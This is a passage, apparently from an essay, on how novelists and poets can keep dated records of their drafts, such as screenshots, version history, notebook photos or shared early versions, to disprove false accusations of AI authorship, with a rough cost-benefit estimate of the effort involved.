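Caswell offers a practical answer to much of this. She saves a screenshot of her first outline, a link to the version history, a note on what changed and a dated PDF, and calls this "minimal effort, maximum proof". She suggests doing it only for larger work, not for every email.

Keeping records is worth a novelist's time. At ten minutes a month, it takes four hours over two years. If one novelist in a hundred faces a false accusation that would cost $20,000, and good records always defeat it, those four hours save $200 on average. Poets have less to gain. Keeping records for 40 poems at five minutes each takes more than three hours, and the poems often pay little or nothing.

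Records that take little effort to keep are also better than Caswell's other suggestions, which include reusing personal slang and adding one structural quirk to each draft. Anyone can ask a chatbot for slang and quirks, and honest writers who add them are changing their prose to suit suspicious readers.

Poets who dislike computers can easily gather evidence of authorship without logging their working hours. They can photograph a notebook page, mail a draft to a friend or read an early version to a workshop. Each of these provides a date or a witness, and the poet decides what to share. But poets have to do this before they are accused, and many of the poems that magazines will receive over the next few years have already been written without such a record.
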